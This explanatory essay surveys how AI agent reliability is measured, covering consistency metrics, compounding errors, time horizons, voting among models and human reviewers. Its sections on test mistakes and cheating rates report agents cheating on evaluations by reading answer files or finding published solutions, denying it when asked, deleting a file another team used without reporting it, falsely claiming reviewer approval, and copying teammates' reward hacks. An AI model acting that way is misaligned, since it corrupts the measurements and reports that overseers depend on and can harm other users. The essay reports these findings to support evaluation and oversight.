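*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure agents' reliability separately from their average success. It defines twelve metrics for four dimensions of reliability taken from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
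| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take the actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal accuracy |
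| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats or tool names change |
| | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
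| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With many runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. Their safety formula multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are. An agent that makes a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that makes a grave violation in 1%, although few companies would consider them equally safe.

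They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24.

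Each agent attempted every task five times, with the models' randomness set to zero where the provider allowed it. Further runs used five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with 20% probability, or changed the format of the data. After each task, the agent reported its confidence, and another language model checked its work for rule violations.

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the two years, although newer models were much more accurate. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, so agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task.

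Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats. Many did worse when someone reworded the request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", though the size of the drop varied widely between models. This may seem surprising, because rewording a request doesn't make the task harder.

Calibration clearly improved in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Calibration can improve without discrimination improving. For example, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which results to check.

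Recent models also broke far fewer rules. The most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

The finding that reliability has hardly improved depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues calculated the overall score. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it. Another two-ninths comes from whether the agent takes the same actions at the same cost, but most customers wouldn't count it as a failure if an agent issued the right refund through different steps. The outcome metric also scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. An agent that used to fail a hard task every time and now completes it half the time drops from 1 to 0 on that task. The overall score may therefore have risen so little partly because agents now sometimes complete tasks they used to fail every time.

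Rabanser and colleagues list other limitations. They used two benchmarks with one set of tools and procedures for each, and a different set might change the results. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. Developers often need some randomness to get the best accuracy, so the tests may have overestimated how consistent agents are in practice.

They also answer the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway, so reliability needs no separate measurement. They agree that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. But they note that current agents are far from that limit, and they expect the gap to persist because developers keep designing harder benchmarks. Even when agents are equally accurate, it matters whether their failures are confined to known tasks.

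This reply holds, but less strongly as accuracy rises. If the steady and erratic agents both reached 99% accuracy, the erratic one would score 0.96 for outcome consistency, close to the steady agent's 1. But the difference would be large again over many runs. With 100 runs of each task, pass^k would be 99% for the steady agent and 37% for the erratic one.

### How errors compound

A long task resembles many repeated runs, because the agent has to succeed at every step. If each step has a 95% chance of success, independent of the others, the agent completes ten steps in a row about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$) and a hundred steps only about 0.6% of the time. To complete a hundred steps 90% of the time, it needs about 99.9% reliability on each step.

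The calculation assumes that one bad step ruins the task. Agents can often notice and undo a mistake, which can greatly change the result. A coding agent that runs the tests after every edit gets many chances to recover, but an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account may get none.

The same arithmetic also gives a reason for optimism, which Akshit Sinha and colleagues set out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the number of steps an agent can complete half the time is

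$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's per-step success rate from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but lets it complete tasks ten times as long. A developer who sees scores levelling off near 100% might therefore wrongly conclude that further improvement isn't worth the money, even though it could let the agent finish a week's work instead of an afternoon's.

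This argument shows that extra nines can be worth far more than one would expect from the change in the score, but it doesn't reduce the effort needed to reach them. Under the power law with $a = 0.5$, cutting the failure rate per step tenfold takes 100 times the effort, so the feasible task length grows only with the square root of effort.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether reliability per step stays constant. They gave models a simple task, adding up numbers from a list in the prompt, so that failures could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge. Accuracy still fell as the task went on. Models made more mistakes when the earlier text contained their own mistakes, and using a larger model did not prevent this. Models that reasoned before each answer were much less affected.

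### Ord's half-life

In practice it is hard to say what counts as one step, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task by how long a person needs to complete it. He drew on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), in which METR tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. METR reports each agent's *time horizon*, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing.

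Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Statisticians call this chance the *hazard rate*. If it is constant, an agent with a 50% time horizon of $h$ completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and $h$ is the agent's half-life. An agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. For a required success probability $q$, the longest suitable task is

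$$t_q = h \times \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}.$$

By Ord's formula, an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 90% horizon is about a seventh, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original tests, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which the formula converts to a 99% horizon of about 51 seconds.

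METR's 80% horizons provide a check on the formula. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts 19 minutes and METR estimated 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But across the models METR tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, while the formula predicts about three times. Later models have departed further from the formula. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The formula, which assumes a constant hazard, predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

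In 2026 Ord changed his mind. As Zhao reports, he concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". His revised view followed work by Hamilton (2026), who fitted the curve

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^\kappa},$$

where $s$ sets the time scale. A value of $\kappa = 1$ means a constant hazard, and a lower value means that success falls quickly at first and more slowly later. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours.

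| | Constant hazard | $\kappa = 0.9$ | $\kappa = 0.6$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest task at 80% success | 97 minutes | 85 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Longest task at 90% success | 46 minutes | 37 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Chance of completing a 20-hour task | 6% | 9% | 20% |

A declining hazard improves the odds of success on very long tasks, but it shortens the 99% horizon from minutes to seconds, which is bad for anyone who wants high reliability. These 99% figures are extrapolations, because METR had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. Curves that nearly agree at 50% can differ more than tenfold at 99%.

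### Why the curves don't settle it

The curves combine tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty. Ord noted in 2025 that this alone could make the hazard appear to decline. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones, and half of the tasks at each length are hard. It fails 28% of one-hour tasks. But from ten-hour to eleven-hour tasks, its success rate falls by only 7% of its value, because nearly all its remaining successes are on easy tasks. The hazard seems to decline even though it is constant on every task. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar effect with repeated attempts at mathematics problems, where exponential falls on single problems averaged out to a power law.

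Zhao proves that none of these curves, however precisely fitted, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs can help. If the hazard is constant on each task, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as completing one task four times as long. The task length at which an agent succeeds four times in a row with 50% probability should therefore be a quarter of its usual horizon. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao cites, found that on METR's data this length was shorter than the usual horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Under Zhao's model, this suggests a hazard that rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised conclusion.

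But this reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments with two open models, giving them the same opening steps as part of a shorter or longer job. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the opening steps every time. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for much of the effect. The tasks were artificial, so the results don't show how large the effect is in METR's tests, but they are a reason to doubt any formula that treats a long task as a chain of short ones.

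So nobody can reliably use an agent's 50% horizon to calculate how long a task it can complete 99% of the time. Finding out requires measuring it over many runs of fairly short tasks.

Time horizons have also grown quickly. Using METR's original estimate that they double every seven months, Ord calculated that each additional nine of reliability (such as going from 99% to 99.9%) at a fixed task length would take about two years. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would add about one nine a year if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task. The post forecasts slower growth starting in 2026 or 2027.

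The newest horizons are also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best agents complete almost all of them. As of early October, METR had last updated its public figures in May.

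### Mistakes in the tests

When some of a test's official answers are wrong, a developer may treat a score of 95% as the practical maximum and stop looking at the remaining 5%. Real failures can then go unnoticed among the faulty questions.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues checked questions from 15 popular benchmarks and corrected or removed those that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Even the best models still scored below 100% on the remaining questions, so the faulty questions did not account for all of their errors. They made mistakes on easy questions, including primary-school arithmetic problems, and some of the mistakes followed a pattern that the researchers could reproduce with new questions.

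Errors can be much more common in tests of agents. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks were faulty. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were considerably more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Calibration improved the most. An agent that does a task correctly and is confident that it did looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. But consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks can't explain those weaknesses.

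Faulty tests can also make agents look better than they are by giving them credit for work they did not do. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 runs in which 22 leading models attempted cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but more than a third of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from a file in the test system. Excluding those passes, the pass rate was 26.1%. Strict warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings made four models cheat more.

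Britain's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested in July 2026. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of the models would not admit to cheating when the testers asked. Testers therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

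### What a 0.8% cheating rate means

Some newer models cheat much less often. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares 20 models on ordinary tasks where an agent could take a dishonest or harmful shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

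At a cheating rate of 0.8%, a company that runs 10,000 such tasks a day would have about 80 cases daily. A project that needs 100 tasks would have a 55% chance of at least one case, since $1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55$. The company would also have to find those cases, which is difficult when the agent has disguised a failure as a success.

These figures depend on the scenarios tested. The 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios, so the model might cheat 0.8% of the time in every scenario, or 20% of the time in one and never in the others. In the second case, a company whose tasks resemble that one scenario would face 25 times the published rate. Gray Swan also chose scenarios that offer an opportunity to cheat. If only one in twenty of a company's tasks offers such an opportunity, 10,000 tasks would produce about four cases of cheating instead of 80. The small sample makes the rates uncertain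 too. For Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Data from real use are scarcer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found serious cases of misrepresented success in around 2%. In some, agents claimed that a reviewer had approved their changes when none had. This rate isn't directly comparable to Gray Swan's because the tasks and the definition differ.

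Multiplying a rate by the number of tasks also assumes that agents cheat independently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. The share was 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34% even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a team.

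### One model with two scores

An agent's reliability also depends on its *harness*, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, run by the organisation ARC Prize, provides an extreme example. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Scores depend on whether the model solves the levels and how efficiently it plays.

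In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. Its score was about 30 points lower without that harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar gap, scoring 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*).

The harnesses differ in what the model retains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard one lets a model carry forward notes it has selected. OpenAI's harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compresses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had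 got past the first level with the standard harness.

Both scores are legitimate, and they measure different things. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, which makes the comparison fairer, while the adapted one comes closer to what a customer could get by choosing the right settings. But a customer who leaves those settings off may get a much less reliable agent than the one advertised. Even a perfect score on a limited number of games doesn't rule out future failures, by the rule of three.

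*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the ranking of agents can also change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge that scores the agents.

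## Second checks by voting, other models and people

A developer who can't make one component reliable enough can add more components and compare their answers. Suppose three programs each fail once in 1,000 uses, and the system returns whatever answer at least two of them give. If each program fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the vote goes wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

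The first term covers the three ways exactly two programs can fail, and the second covers all three failing. For $p = 0.001$, the combined failure rate is about three in a million. Using three programs instead of one triples the running cost but cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

This gain disappears quickly if the programs share even a few failures. In the table, each program still fails once in 1,000 uses, but some of those failures happen on inputs where all three fail.

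| Share of each program's failures common to all three | Failures of the vote per million uses |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3 |
| 1% | 13 |
| 10% | 102 |
| 50% | 501 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give an example of a system that takes a majority vote among three versions of a control program. The program runs once a second, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the vote fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without assuming independence, they could say only that the chance is between zero and about 1 in 100. (The upper limit should be about half that, because the vote fails only when two versions fail together.) Testing can't easily narrow this range, because showing that two versions fail together less than once in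 a billion runs takes about as many runs as testing the whole system to that standard.

### Programs by different authors

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to one another, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The finished programs then vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of this idea. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

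Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. Shared teaching does not explain these joint failures, since the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved students from both universities.

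Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs too.

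About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch individual slips but miss the misconceptions that many programmers share. If so, the faults that remain after testing will be more alike than those removed. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the same faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures.

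The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that assuming independence overstates the benefit of voting, not that voting is useless. Littlewood and Rushby point to Airbus flight controls, which had flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure in the parts that use diverse software. That record is encouraging, but it can't show how much of the reliability came from diversity and how much from careful engineering.

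### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A year before the experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why people who work separately can still produce programs that fail together. Take all the programs that competent programmers might write for a job, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them that fail on input $x$. Now pick two of these programs at random. On that input, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

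$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time in one room and 60% of the time in another. If someone picks the room at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. Seeing one tail makes it more likely that the coins are in the second room. Similarly, when one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the next program is more likely to fail too.

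The effect can be large when failures are rare. In one of their examples, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs. The average program fails on about 1 input in 5,000. But when one program fails on an input, the chance that a second also fails on it is about 3%, compared with 0.02% if failures were independent. A developer would need 17 programs to get the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, rather than the five calculated by assuming independence.

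Some inputs may cause most programs to fail, and voting makes failure on those inputs more likely. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of eleven is wrong 75% of the time. As the number of voters grows, the vote's failure rate therefore approaches the share of inputs that more than half of the programs get wrong, and adding more programs does not remove these failures.

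### Different models, the same mistakes

AI has made N-version programming cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with coding agents in place of students. The experiment used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. On the next million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

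Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed only about 0.3 times. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, more than the average single program. This would be expected if a minority of the programs shared one misunderstanding, since two of them in a group would give the same wrong answer and outvote the third program. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Changing the programming language doesn't seem to have helped. Shape of Code counts 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs.

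*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from the same model, the gain was less than 30% of that amount.

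The largest study of shared mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

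Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this agreement, but they probably aren't the main cause. If the official answer is wrong, two models that give the right answer count as making the same mistake. This would affect the best models most, because they make fewer real mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that they missed in the same direction on the same questions. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error by only about 5%. On two of the four data sets, combining the models did not reduce their bias, though it would have reduced it almost fourfold if their errors had been independent.

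A vote among many models often does no better than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting provides no way to tell which model that is. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a vote cannot be right when every model is wrong. On one mathematics benchmark, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above about 95%.

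Developers also use panels of models to judge other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel of $k$ judges is worth from the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

For nine leading models, $\bar\phi$ was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The items asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the official answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

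For one model checking another, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept the same false statement. If they accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the chance is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Correlation matters more as the models improve. With $\rho = 0.3$, two models that each accept 10% of false statements both accept 3.7% of them, about four times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. If each accepts only 0.1%, both accept 0.03%, about 300 times the rate expected under independence. When both models are rarely wrong and equally accurate, a checker with this correlation misses about 30% of the first model's mistakes, so it adds only about half a nine of reliability. With the same correlation, a more accurate checker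 that accepts only 0.02% of false statements would miss about 13% of the mistakes of a model that accepts 0.1%.

Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing models from different families did little to reduce shared false acceptances. They tested 15 models, reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one reading method, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, shared false acceptances rose slightly. Individual accuracy mattered more than correlation because these models made many mistakes. By the formula, the same drop in correlation would help more with two very accurate models, removing more than a quarter of their shared mistakes.

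### A million steps without an error

Voting can also work extremely well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves, so a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would make about a thousand mistakes.

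A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, produced each move. Each call included a general strategy for the puzzle, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new positions, which went into the next call. Because no call included a long history, the error rate per move stayed about the same however many disks there were.

For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

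$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.999$, taking the first answer for each move gives practically no chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Under the logarithmic law, the lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, which required more than three million calls. Nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each move, because few moves needed more. They had estimated beforehand that the small model would cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models, including ones that made fewer mistakes per move. The system then solved the puzzle without error.

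It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Above about 700 tokens (the short chunks in which models read and write text), the error rate rose from around 1 in 1,000 to around 1 in 10, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and it kept writing. Discarding these answers had little effect on the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one on that move, more votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

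The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The prompt supplies a strategy, a few lines of text describe the whole situation, each move has one right answer, and a program can immediately check whether two answers match. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan, and they leave finding the plan to future work. Writing a legal brief or diagnosing a patient doesn't divide into a million small steps with known answers, and two good briefs will rarely match word for word.

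In general, repetition removes random errors and leaves systematic ones. If a model is more likely to give the right answer to a question than any particular wrong one, a vote over enough runs will almost certainly produce the right answer. If a wrong answer is the most likely, more votes only make that answer more certain to win. In the earlier example of two agents that each scored 90%, a majority vote over eleven runs would raise the erratic agent's score to 99.97% and leave the steady agent's at 90%. A developer should find out which kind of error a product makes before paying for more votes.

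### People who check a product that rarely fails

Human reviewers also miss some failures. If a product fails on 1 in 1,000 outputs and its reviewer misses 20% of those failures, 1 in 5,000 outputs is a failure that reaches a user. The miss rate must be measured on this product's failures, because it may be much higher for them than for mistakes in general. Errors are harder to notice in smooth text, as Bar-Hillel warned, and an input that is hard for the model may also be hard for the reviewer.

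The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. They also lose skills they don't use, and the cases where they have to step in tend to be the hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need their operators least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

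Later experiments support her. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. More automation improved performance while the automation worked, and worsened it when the automation failed. People also had a poorer grasp of the situation. The harm was most likely when a system went from helping people interpret information to choosing an action for them. The meta-analysis summarised results by statistical significance, so it gives the direction of these effects but no overall figure for their size.

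In visual-search experiments, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures and varied how often a tool was present.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | Missed tools per 1,000 pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

People gave up sooner when tools were rare. Rarity affects experts too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists who later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the patients had cancer, missed 12%.

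Loss of skill has also begun to show up in medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop.

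Reviewers of written AI output also follow it too readily. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who got the unaltered advice. Because errors were common, the experiment doesn't show how people's attention changes as bad advice becomes rarer. In an annotation experiment with 2,784 people, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) found that participants accepted more wrong AI suggestions when they had to type in the correction themselves. The extra work seems to have discouraged them from finding fault.

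### How a better product can let more errors through

Suppose a company replaces a product with one that makes half as many errors. The reviewer, who now finds little to correct, starts to skim.

| | Old product | New product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in 10,000 outputs | 100 | 50 |
| Share of errors the reviewer misses | 20% | 60% |
| Errors that reach users | 20 | 30 |

The new product makes half as many errors, but users see 50% more errors. This happens whenever the reviewer's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the product's error rate falls. The effect is limited because a reviewer can't miss more than 100% of the errors. If the new product made only 10 errors in 10,000 outputs, users would see fewer errors than before even if the reviewer stopped reading.

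This reversal did not happen in Wolfe's pictures. The share of tools that people missed rose about fourfold as tools became fifty times rarer, so the number of missed tools kept falling. The danger is greatest when a modest improvement changes how people work. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) found such a reversal in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters who assessed job applications with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and assessed them less accurately than those with the worse AI.

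John D. Cook's blog post *The valley of medium reliability* describes the same pattern with everyday examples. Early satellite navigation was so poor that drivers checked its suggestions, and it became dangerous when it got just good enough that they stopped checking. Cook offers no data, but the arithmetic shows when such a valley exists and that a product can get out of it by improving enough.

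### Training, test cases and referral

J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained people to run a simulated life-support system with an automatic diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. Some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid later gave one.

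Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways of getting people to find more of the rare targets, and most had little effect. One that worked was a short burst of practice in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. They then stayed more alert during a long stretch with few targets. The practice mainly made people more willing to report a target, without making them better at telling targets from other objects, so it also brings some additional false alarms.

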